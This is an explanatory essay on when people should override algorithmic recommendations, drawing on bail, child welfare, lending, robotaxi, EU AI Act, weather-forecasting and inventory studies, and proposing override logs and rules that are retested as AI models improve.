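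Neither staff discretion nor an algorithmic tool has a consistent effect on racial gaps in child welfare. *Better Together?* (2025) found in a field experiment that giving staff a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found no sign that Allegheny County staff added to earlier racial injustice by following the tool's recommendations selectively. An agency has to check its own records to see whether its overrides narrow or widen racial gaps.

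The same reason can also express either a prediction or a value. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post on the Allegheny study, quotes a worker who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The county can test this as a prediction by checking whether old prison terms still help predict harm to children. If they do, the worker could still argue that an old prison term should not count against a parent forever. That argument would apply to every parent with an old prison term, and the county could act on it by removing those terms from the score.

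## Write the override rule and keep score

To decide which overrides to allow, a court has to find out which ones have helped. This is hard with bail because judges differ both in how well they predict and in how many people they are willing to release. A strict judge who releases only the safest defendants will see few of them miss court, even if she judges difficult cases poorly.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to separate leniency from skill. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The law there let them consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a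 new arrest, so they were all supposed to pursue the same goal.

### Comparing judges at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with what the tool would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. In an invented example, a strict judge releases 70% of her defendants, and 10% of those commit misconduct. A lenient judge releases 90%, and 13% of those do. If the tool had released the 70% of defendants with the lowest scores, 8% would have committed misconduct, and if it had released the lowest 90%, 14% would have. The strict judge therefore did two points worse than the tool and the lenient judge one point better, even though the strict judge had the lower misconduct rate.

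In general, a judge's score is

*D* = *M*(judge) − *M*(tool at the judge's release rate)

where *M* is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does, but draws the line in a different place, scores zero. A score above zero means that she predicts worse than the tool, however strict or lenient she is.

The tool's half of this comparison is hard to measure because the tool would have released some defendants whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. Counting only the defendants whom the judges released could make the tool look better than it is, because the judges may have jailed the most dangerous of the low-scoring defendants.

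The court's rota helped to solve this problem. Judges worked rotating shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, it was close to random which judge each one got. The judges' defendants were therefore alike on average, even in ways that nobody had recorded. This allowed the researchers to estimate the missing outcomes in four steps:

1. Choose a cutoff on the risk score and take every defendant at or below it.
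2. For each judge, find the share of these defendants she released and the share of the released who committed misconduct.
3. Plot the judges as points, draw a line through them and extend it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone below the cutoff would have no missing outcomes, so the line's height at 100% is an estimate of the misconduct rate if the tool released them all.
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs to get the tool's misconduct rate at each release rate from about 70% to 100%.

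At most of the lower cutoffs, at least one judge had released everyone, so the line needed little extrapolation. With no cutoff, it gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants.

The judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the tool at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and the other 10% did better. They also estimate that nearly 70% did worse than a lottery. Releasing defendants by lottery would produce a misconduct rate of 14.7% however many were released, so a judge does worse than a lottery if the defendants they release have a higher rate. The 70% estimate is rough, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 90% estimate.

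These results depend on extending the line correctly. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge, and used best-case and worst-case bounds for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. The researchers also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, in case judges cared more about some kinds than others, and the result was almost the same, at 91%. A newer machine learning model would have beaten 95% of the judges.

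The method works only where everyone must pursue the same goal. Angelova and colleagues point out that it would be hard to use for sentencing or college admissions, where people may legitimately pursue several goals. Someone who gave up a little accuracy to serve another goal would look unskilled.

### What the better judges used

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and records, but they differed in how they used facts that the tool ignored. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the tool's own inputs. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, while the better judges did better than theirs, so whatever the better judges added to those inputs was useful.

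Most of the judges' extra information came from a written report, because they usually decided before the hearing. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race. The court's records show that the weaker judges were less willing to release people who had an out-of-state address or no phone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They also gave too little weight to warning signs that pretrial staff had noted, which did predict misconduct.

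Recent events affected the weaker judges too. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while out awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases.

Prediction may not explain the whole difference. The better judges were about 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions, such as treatment, and about 10 percentage points less likely to set cash bail. If treatment kept people out of trouble, some of these judges' advantage came from what they ordered rather than from whom they released.

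### Choosing a rule

The simplest rule is to forbid overrides. In the bail city, this would have prevented about 300 cases of misconduct a year without jailing more people. But it would also have lost the better judges' contribution, and nobody could help the defendant who is in hospital or step in when the tool breaks down. A ban makes most sense for frequent, low-stakes decisions that people can appeal.

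A less drastic rule allows overrides only for a named fact that someone else can check, such as a hospital admission or a record that belongs to another person. This keeps false alarms rare and documents the reason for each override. The rule has to exclude facts that the tool already scores, because otherwise people will count them twice, as the federal probation officers did. But it also excludes some useful information. The warning signs that the weaker judges neglected were mostly opinions by pretrial staff that a defendant posed a threat, which were informative but couldn't be confirmed with a phone call. A court that adopts the rule should therefore test these opinions as inputs to the tool, as Dawes and colleagues recommend for subjective impressions.

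Banks often limit the number of overrides. The FDIC (2024), a US bank regulator, tells its examiners that a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score". A limit caps the total damage and encourages people to save their overrides for the strongest cases. But exceptions don't arrive at a steady rate, and someone who has used up her allowance by November may have to ignore a broken leg in December. Fewer overrides may not mean better ones either, since judges in the bail city who overrode less often were no more accurate. It is safer to review overrides when they reach the limit than to ban any more.

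For forecasts, an institution can instead set a maximum or minimum size for changes. Demand planners' larger changes did better than their small ones, so a maximum would block many useful changes. A minimum would remove many poor ones, though planners could get around it by making bigger changes.

A second reviewer helps if her judgment is independent of the first's. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 10 real exceptions, one reviewer caught 80% of the exceptions but wrongly flagged 2% of routine cases, so the overrides added about 8 errors overall. If a second reviewer with the same abilities judges every case independently, and the court acts only when both flag it, they catch about 6 exceptions with almost no false alarms, which means about 6 fewer errors than the algorithm alone would make. But two people who read the same file tend to make the same mistakes. If the second reviewer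 confirms three-quarters of the first one's false alarms, the overrides add about 5 errors. This may be why the probation officers' overrides did poorly even with supervisors' approval. A second reviewer is more useful if she checks the fact at its source or forms her view before she sees her colleague's.

An institution could also let only people with a proven record override the algorithm. Skill seems to last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that judges' results in the two halves correlated at 0.64, after allowing for chance. Years of experience did not predict skill, so seniority would be a poor substitute for a record.

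It is hard to tell which judges are skilled. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too noisy to measure any one judge's performance reliably. If an unskilled judge's overrides are right half the time by luck, that judge has about a 3% chance of getting at least 60 out of 100 right. In a court with 62 such judges, about two would do so and might wrongly gain the authority to override.

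When people keep overriding an algorithm in the same direction, the best response may be to change the threshold. Banks do this routinely. The FDIC describes managers weighing the revenue from approving more applicants against the extra bad loans, then moving the cut-off score. Changing the threshold treats everyone with the same score alike, but it can't correct a tool that ranks people in the wrong order or help with a single unusual case.

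Some banks also have a person review applicants whose scores fall within a certain range. If that range surrounds the cut-off, approving and rejecting an applicant have similar expected costs, so a modest piece of new information can change the right decision and a mistake costs little. The reviewer still needs new information, and won't see an applicant whose score is far from the cut-off, even when there is a broken-leg fact about that person.

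A court could combine these rules. It could let any judge act on a confirmed fact that the tool lacks, let judges override the tool after rereading the same file only if their track records justify it, and send disagreements about the cutoff to whoever sets it.

### Letting software choose what people review

All these rules rely on people to notice which cases need human judgment, and people may not be good at that. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Researchers have therefore built systems that choose those cases.

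In *learning to defer*, software passes whole cases to a person. Developers collect past cases with the model's answer, a person's answer and the correct one, and a second program learns from them where the person tends to do better. If the model is wrong in 20% of cases like the new one and a doctor is wrong in 12%, the doctor would prevent 8 errors in every 100 such cases. She should take the case unless her time on those 100 cases is worth more than preventing the 8 errors.

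Those error rates come from past cases, so they are least reliable for an unfamiliar case, which may be when a person is most needed. The program also can't refer a case to a person because of a fact that nobody entered. It is better suited to finding familiar kinds of case that the model handles badly.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divide the work more finely. An AI system scores every aspect of a case, and a *dispatching rule* selects a few aspects for a person to judge as well. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking about one aspect is

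value = *b*² × *v*

where *v* is the variance in the person's judgment that the AI's scores can't predict, and *b* measures how strongly that unpredicted part affects the outcome. If the AI rates the clarity of every paper two points too high, *v* is zero. The developer can subtract two points, and asking a reviewer adds nothing. If the AI gives almost every paper the same score for rigour while reviewers' scores vary widely, *v* is large, and the question is worth asking as long as rigour matters to the final decision.

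Tan and colleagues tested this on up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They split each review into ten aspects and tried to predict each paper's average score. When they used reviewers' judgments on only three aspects, the average error was within 0.013 points of the error with all ten. The predictions were much worse when they chose the aspects on which the AI and the reviewers disagreed most, because a large disagreement may be only a constant bias.

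The test was easier than real use would be, because a language model extracted the judgments from finished reviews, which already reflected what the reviewer thought of the paper overall. In real use, reviewers would answer questions about three aspects directly. The best three aspects were also the same for every paper, so the result supports a shorter questionnaire more than it supports choosing different questions for each case. A court could use the same idea by asking pretrial staff one or two questions whose answers aren't in the file, such as whether anything would physically prevent the defendant from attending.

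Software could also leave the decision with an expert and warn her when a score is unreliable. One sign of an unreliable score is that an equally good model would have given a different one. Lee and colleagues studied how much such differences matter at a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models of similar accuracy, one on applicants from the previous year and the other on applicants from the previous two years. The models placed 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which of the two scores admissions officers saw.

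Which score the officers saw made little difference. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers treated the score as one input among many, so its arbitrary part did not carry over into their decisions.

The officers may also have paid the scores little attention. Applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, but this would have happened even if nobody had seen the scores, because the models had learned to predict the officers' decisions. The data don't rule out an effect of about one percentage point, which would be substantial when only about 4% of these applicants got in. In Kentucky, by contrast, bail decisions shifted sharply when a law attached a recommendation to the risk level. The admissions scores came with no recommendation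 or cutoff, which may have made them easy to set aside.

The officers never saw both scores or a warning that the models disagreed, so the experiment can't show whether such a warning would help. One practical problem is that warning officers about every disagreement would have meant flagging almost three-quarters of the applicants.

### When unfamiliar cases arrive together

Passing cases to people works only while enough people are free to take them. Unfamiliar cases often share a cause, such as a storm or a new law, so they can arrive all at once.

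This happened to the robotaxi company Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

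According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's regulator, some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

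The backlog also affected the people handling the emergency. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

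A queue can fail suddenly. In an invented example, ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute from cars, and five requests a minute normally arrive, so nobody waits. If a power cut raises this to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute, even though the workers are as fast and accurate as before. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and the next car will wait 15 minutes.

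Waymo wrote its confirmation rule when it had fewer cars, and the rule had worked in smaller power cuts. The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in confirmation requests and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there need to ask less often. One decision about the area can then replace hundreds about single junctions. Similarly, if a storm closed the roads on a day with 300 hearings, a court could postpone the hearings instead of asking judges to reconsider 300 risk scores.

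An override rule should also state what happens until a person responds, because waiting can cause harm even when it seems cautious. A car that waits at a junction blocks traffic, and a defendant who waits for a review may spend the night in jail.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, a ban on overrides would be illegal for many important systems. Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and stop it safely. All these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

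When a system identifies people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit and law enforcement, from 2 December 2027. The law firm Garrigues gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products.

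Article 14 protects the ability to override, but it does not require anyone to check whether overrides improve decisions. An institution could probably ask for a written reason for each override and keep a log without breaching the article. A fixed limit on overrides would be harder to reconcile with the words "in any particular situation", because people who had reached the limit could no longer override.

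### A log of 200 overrides

In a useful log, the judge records each override before anyone knows the outcome. She writes down the predicted risk, the risk cutoff, her decision and her reason, with evidence for any new fact. She also says whether she would still override if the predicted risk were right, and whether she would if the cutoff were right. Someone who doesn't know the outcome then sorts the entries by type of override. Otherwise, a judge whose prediction turned out to be wrong could later say she had acted out of mercy.

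In this invented log, a bail tool recommends detention when a defendant's risk of missing court is above 30%, and judges have overridden it to release 200 defendants.

| Kind of override | Number | Missed hearings predicted by the tool | Actual missed hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 120 | 48 | 60 |
| Novelty | 30 | 12 | 1 |
| Value | 50 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 200 | 78 | 79 |

The results differed by the judges' reasons for overriding, although the total doesn't show it, since 79 people missed court and the tool predicted 78. The novelty overrides went very well. The judges had confirmed facts such as hospital stays, and only one of the 30 defendants missed court instead of the predicted 12. The routine overrides went badly, and 60 of the 120 defendants missed court. At their average risk of 40%, chance alone would usually produce between 37 and 59 missed hearings, so the result suggests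 that the judges picked people who were riskier than their scores indicated.

The routine overrides look even worse when compared at the same release rate. To release 120 more people, the court could have taken those with the lowest scores above the line. If their average risk was 33%, about 40 of them would have missed court, 20 fewer than among the people the judges chose.

A court that saw only the total might ban all overrides and lose the 30 good ones, or allow them all and keep the 120 bad ones. If it sorts the log, it can stop most overrides based on a second reading of the file and make it easier to report a confirmed fact.

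The court knows how all 200 cases turned out because every override was a release. When a judge detains someone whom the tool would have released, the court can't log how that person would have behaved if released. To score those overrides, the court would need to compare judges who receive similar cases, as Angelova and colleagues did.

For the 50 value overrides, the 18 missed hearings support the tool's estimate, but the court can't tell from them whether keeping the other 32 people out of jail was worth it. If there had been 28 missed hearings, the court would have learned that the tool understated the risk for this group, and the judges might have wanted to reconsider.

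A better score for value overrides measures whether the law allows judges to consider the value and whether they apply it consistently. In this log, the judges released all 50 people because they would have lost their jobs if jailed. The court looks up everyone else who had a job and a similar risk, and finds 30 more people, all detained by other judges. So 50 of 80 people in the same position went free, and which ones did depended on the judge they got. If the law allows judges to consider jobs, the people who set the line can decide whether having a job should raise it, and apply that decision to all 80.

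## Retest as AI improves: unfamiliar cases

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the doctor is right half the time. If a new version of the AI reaches 98% and the doctor stays at 90%, she will be right in only about 16% of their disagreements.

If *h* is her accuracy and *a* is the AI's, the share of disagreements in which she is right is

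*h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)]

In 1,000 cases, the better AI makes 20 errors, and the doctor has the right answer in 18 of them. She is wrong in 98 cases that the AI gets right, so overriding it at every disagreement would correct 18 errors and add 98. She would be right in a smaller share of disagreements if she and the AI tended to get the same hard cases wrong. For example, if she were right in only 10 of the AI's 20 errors, with the same overall accuracy, she would be right in 10% of disagreements.

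She can still improve on the AI if she has information it lacks or can recognise where it fails. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 patients have a condition that is missing from the AI's past data, and the AI is right about 40% of them while she is right about 80%. When they disagree about these patients, she is right 86% of the time, however accurate the AI is on the other 990.

But a better AI may shrink that group. In the earlier break-even example, a reviewer could wrongly flag about 1% of routine cases before she did more harm than good. If a new model halves the number of exceptions and is right in 98% of routine cases, her limit falls to about 0.4%, so an override rule that helped with the old model can do harm with the new one.

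### Forecasters and the best available model

Weather forecasters have corrected computer models for decades, and they find out within days whether they were right. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) compared forecasters' predictions at a US government centre with the output of the models they used. These physics-based models simulate the atmosphere by solving equations for how air, heat and water move.

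To predict daily high temperatures several days ahead, the forecasters started from a statistically corrected forecast based on one American model. Most of their changes in 2012 were small and improved accuracy by about 5%. Their rare changes of 8°F (4.4°C) or more were usually in the right direction and improved accuracy by about 15%. Demand planners' larger changes also did better than their small ones.

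Novak and colleagues took this as evidence that forecasters could recognise when to depart from the model. But the forecasters could also see the output of other models, including a very accurate European one, so some of their large changes may have come from a better model rather than from their own judgment.

The forecasters did less well against a stronger competitor, the statistically corrected ensemble. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts for the same day, usually made by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. After correction, the average of the European ensemble beat the forecasters on temperatures five to seven days ahead. A corrected ensemble roughly tied with them on rainfall, even for downpours of three inches or more in a day. These comparisons covered only 2011 and 2012. Statistical correction works best on errors that repeat, so the average results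 could have hidden an advantage for forecasters in unusual weather.

Tests of overrides should compare them with the best automatic prediction available at the time, because a person can outperform the tool she uses and still do worse than one her employer could have bought.

In the past few years, forecasters have begun using AI weather models, which learn from about 40 years of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in 2025 two such models, from Google DeepMind and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, predicted hurricanes' paths more accurately than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that DeepMind's model was ahead of the official forecasts again in the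 2026 season up to September.

The official forecast already combines people and AI. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025. So forecasters who could see the AI's prediction, along with everything else they had, still had larger errors on average than the AI alone. The difference was sometimes small. Slides from NOAA, the US weather agency, show that for Hurricane Melissa the official forecast beat nearly all the models, and DeepMind's was about as good or slightly better. Novak and colleagues also note that forecasters try to keep successive forecasts consistent as well as accurate, and avoiding sudden shifts in a storm's predicted path may reduce accuracy.

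Hurricane Isaias in October 2026 shows how an override could have gone wrong. Conventional models at first predicted that the storm would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. A forecaster who trusted the majority would have overridden the one model that was right. This is only one storm, and reporters chose it because it was striking, but agreement among models that work in similar ways is generally weak evidence.

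An AI model can be excellent at one part of a forecast and useless at another. Local 10 describes the European Centre's AI model as having no skill in predicting how strong hurricanes would become. A forecaster in 2025 therefore had good reason to ignore the model's predictions of hurricanes' strength but little reason to change its forecasts of their paths.

### Why the verdict on record heat changed

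Past data include many hurricanes but, by definition, no temperatures above the record. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three leading AI models on record-breaking weather. They divided the world into a grid and found every time in 2018 and 2020 when a square was hotter, colder or windier than at any time in the same month from 1979 to 2017. This gave about 163,000 heat records for 2020 alone, though one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring squares.

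Most of the AI models beat HRES, the European Centre's main physics-based model, on temperature overall, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, with larger errors when the weather broke a record by a wider margin. They also tended to fail on the same events. In a press release from KIT (2026), the German institute where Zhang works, co-author Sebastian Engelke said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

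That was in the spring. By October, several papers had given reasons to doubt that the result applied to AI weather models in general.

One reason is the way forecasts are scored. If researchers look only at days when a record was broken, they reward a model for predicting records too often, because its false alarms occur on other days. Zhang and colleagues knew this and also tested cases where the forecast was above the record, and HRES still did better. However, Zhang then joined a group that compared several scores on the same forecasts. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that HRES was generally best on records that occurred, but did worse than all three AI models at longer range on a score that also counted false alarms. The table converts their rates for 2022 into numbers per 1,000 actual heat records.

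| Model | Records predicted | Correct | False alarms | Records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 1,521 | 531 | 990 | 469 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 599 | 301 | 298 | 699 |
| Aurora (AI) | 380 | 268 | 112 | 732 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 366 | 184 | 182 | 816 |

HRES caught about 263 more records than Aurora but also raised about 878 more false alarms. On these counts, HRES is the better choice only if missing a record is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A city that opens cooling centres might well think so, and its choice would reflect its values as much as the quality of the models. The score that favoured the AI models also builds in a value judgement, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues separated how well the models ranked cases from how far their predictions ran too high or too low, and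 found that most of the difference between the models came from predictions running too high or too low. A forecaster could fix much of that by issuing warnings at a slightly lower predicted temperature.

Another reason is that the AI models in the first study each gave a single forecast. Developers usually train such models to minimise squared error, which leads them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 42°C tomorrow and a 70% chance of 36°C, and the local record is 40°C. The model would predict the average, 37.8°C, and so miss every record of this kind, even if it has learned the odds perfectly. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can predict 42°C and will catch some of the records, but it will also raise some false alarms.

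A fairer test is whether a model gives the record a sensible probability. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. The first column shows how often a record was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, for forecasts up to five days ahead. The second shows how much each system improved the Brier score for predicting records three days ahead.

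| System | Records above every forecast | Improvement on the physics ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | 39–45% | – |
| Physics ensemble, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% |

A forecaster who relied on the uncorrected physics ensemble would have had no warning of about two records in five. Statistical correction fixed this but made the ensemble overpredict records, which occurred only about 72% as often as the corrected probabilities implied. For WeatherNext 2, records occurred about 97% as often as its probabilities implied. The AI ensembles also did better at 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. At those stations, 50% to 52% of records were above every AI forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

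The results also depend on the reference data. Researchers usually check global forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather that combines observations with a model. Wessel and colleagues compared two of these reconstructions for 2022. One contained about 623,000 heat records and the other about 796,000, but only about 317,000 appeared in both. The AI ensembles won clearly when checked against the second, but the results were mixed against the first. If reconstructions differ on which cases broke the record, a forecaster's claim to have spotted one is also hard to score.

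### How far the new result reaches

Wessel and colleagues studied only record heat in one year, and the European Centre has improved its physics ensemble since then. They found that the AI models' forecasts of record heat were no worse than the physics ensemble's, but they do not rule out that AI models struggle to go beyond their past data.

Two other papers from the same month extend the comparison. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of weather far beyond previous records. It measured the margin beyond each record in units of the usual year-to-year variation in the local monthly extreme. If a town's July record is 40°C and its July maximum typically varies by 1.5°C, a temperature of 43°C is two units beyond the record. Four AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold at almost every margin and forecast length, and their lead on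 heat grew with the margin. For wind, their lead shrank at larger margins and in longer-range forecasts.

They also explained why errors that grow with the margin don't necessarily mean that a model has reached its limits. Even a perfect forecast of the average falls short on days chosen for being extreme, and the gap is larger on the most extreme ones. This weakens one of the main arguments in the spring paper. According to Physics World, that paper's team had already begun testing AI models that give a range of outcomes.

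Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for a storm's location than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN tended to underestimate the strongest winds, for which the physics ensemble was closer to the reference data. Anyone planning an evacuation has reason to accept the AI's forecast of a storm's path but treat its peak wind forecast as possibly too low.

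A model's general accuracy doesn't show whether it will handle the next unfamiliar case. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that AI models can learn to run the weather backwards with useful accuracy for about six days. A physical simulation can't do this because small errors grow too quickly. The AI models evidently work differently from physical simulations, so nobody can assume that the two will succeed or fail in the same cases.

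In May 2026, a forecaster who overruled an AI model on record heat could cite a large study in a leading journal. By November, better evidence weighed against doing the same with an AI ensemble, but a rule for overriding AI forecasts of peak cyclone winds still had support. Override rules based on a model's known weakness therefore need an expiry date and should name the model version and kind of forecast they apply to.

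### When the AI makes the override

Language models can now override formulas, as people do. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had language models act as merchants and decide how much stock to order. A standard formula recommended an amount, which the model could follow or override. The model also saw a description of the product, the date and past sales. The score was profit as a share of the revenue from meeting all demand with no stock left over.

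Across 1,320 test cases, the formula scored 0.445 and the language model with the formula's advice scored 0.538. The gain came mostly from cases that the formula's design did not cover. In some tests, orders could fail to arrive. The formula counted the missing stock as still on its way, so it ordered too little and scored 0.154. The language model, which could override the formula, scored 0.385.

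When demand was stable, the formula alone scored 0.802, and letting the language model override it lowered the score to 0.771. The model sometimes mistook random variation for a trend, as demand planners do. Its overrides, much like a person's, helped in unfamiliar cases and did harm in routine ones.

Baek and colleagues then ran a classroom experiment in which 69 participants managed stock for three fashion products, using either the formula alone or both the formula and the language model.

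| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, with the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model, with the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Person, with advice from both | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People who made the final decision improved on the language model, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. They used the same kind of reasoning that let the model improve on the formula. They reacted to sudden changes in demand, expected a blazer to sell better in autumn, and noticed lost orders that the model had overlooked. People and the model had largely the same information, so most of the gain came from differences in what each missed. The advantage disappeared when people gave only occasional guidance.

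The average score could rise without anyone learning from the AI, if weak players copied it and strong players ignored it. To check this, Baek and colleagues calculated the smallest share of people who must have done better with the AI than either they or the AI could have done alone. Suppose 70% of people would score 0.5 or less if we took the better of their own score and the AI's, but only 30% score 0.5 or less when they work with the AI. Then at least 40% of people must have gained from working with it. For the three products, this minimum was about 60%, 30% and 36%. However, the average gain per person was clearly above zero for only one product. For another, it was slightly negative because the AI was already strong on that product.

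The experiment shows that a person without private information can add something to a language model's work, but it doesn't show how long that will last. The main results come from Gemini 3 Flash, a lightweight model that newer ones have overtaken. People would have less to correct if a model reliably detected lost orders.

### Facts that an AI could be given

A person may do better than an AI in an unfamiliar case because she has more facts or because she reasons better from the same facts. An agency can measure how much each matters by giving the AI her facts and testing it again. For example, an AI might be right in 70% of unfamiliar cases when it uses the file, while a caseworker is right in 85%. If the AI reaches 84% when it also has her notes, nearly all of her advantage came from having more facts. The agency still needs her to gather those facts, but it may not need her to make the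 prediction. If the AI reaches only 72% with her notes, most of her advantage comes from her judgment, and she should keep making the decision.

Much of people's advantage over algorithms in the earlier studies seems to have come from information the algorithms lacked. Where people had few extra facts, as in the heart-sound trial, they did badly when the system failed. The better bail judges got most of their extra information from a written report, which a language model could read. A car-parts retailer could put notes of its merchants' conversations with suppliers into its software, though someone would still have to hold the conversations and recognise which remarks mattered.

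A more capable AI still cannot account for a fact missing from its inputs, such as a defendant's stay in hospital, so people who know that fact have an advantage. But a capable AI agent could remove this advantage too, by checking with the hospital before each hearing. People will keep it longest where someone has to be physically present, or where a patient or supplier will tell a person things they would not tell a machine.

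An institution can test a new version of a model on the cases in its override log. Suppose people correctly overrode the old version in 30 unfamiliar cases, and the new version gets 24 of them right from the same inputs. People still improve on the model in the other six. But this test overstates the new version's improvement, because it includes only cases that the old one got wrong. Even a model that was no better overall would get some of them right, while making new errors elsewhere. The institution should also test a random sample of other cases, and choose cases too recent to be in the new model's training data.

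### Evidence from other tasks

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known review of people working with AI, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to gain when people were more accurate than the AI and to lose when the AI was more accurate, as one would expect, since the more accurate of the two is right more often when they disagree. Those experiments used older systems, so they are better evidence about how people handle advice than about what today's AI can do. The newer inventory study, in which the person and the model had similar scores, is an exception to the average result.

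People have lost most of their large lead over AI in forecasting world events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus with questions from May to August 2026. Ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

When a person and an AI forecast about equally well, their forecasts can be combined. If their errors are independent and typically the same size, averaging the two forecasts halves the mean squared error. Even if the person's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, giving her forecast a weight of 20% cuts the AI's mean squared error by 20%, whereas using her forecast alone would quadruple it. These gains depend on the two making different mistakes. If her errors are twice as large and have a correlation of 0.5 with the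 AI's, the best weight for her forecast is zero.

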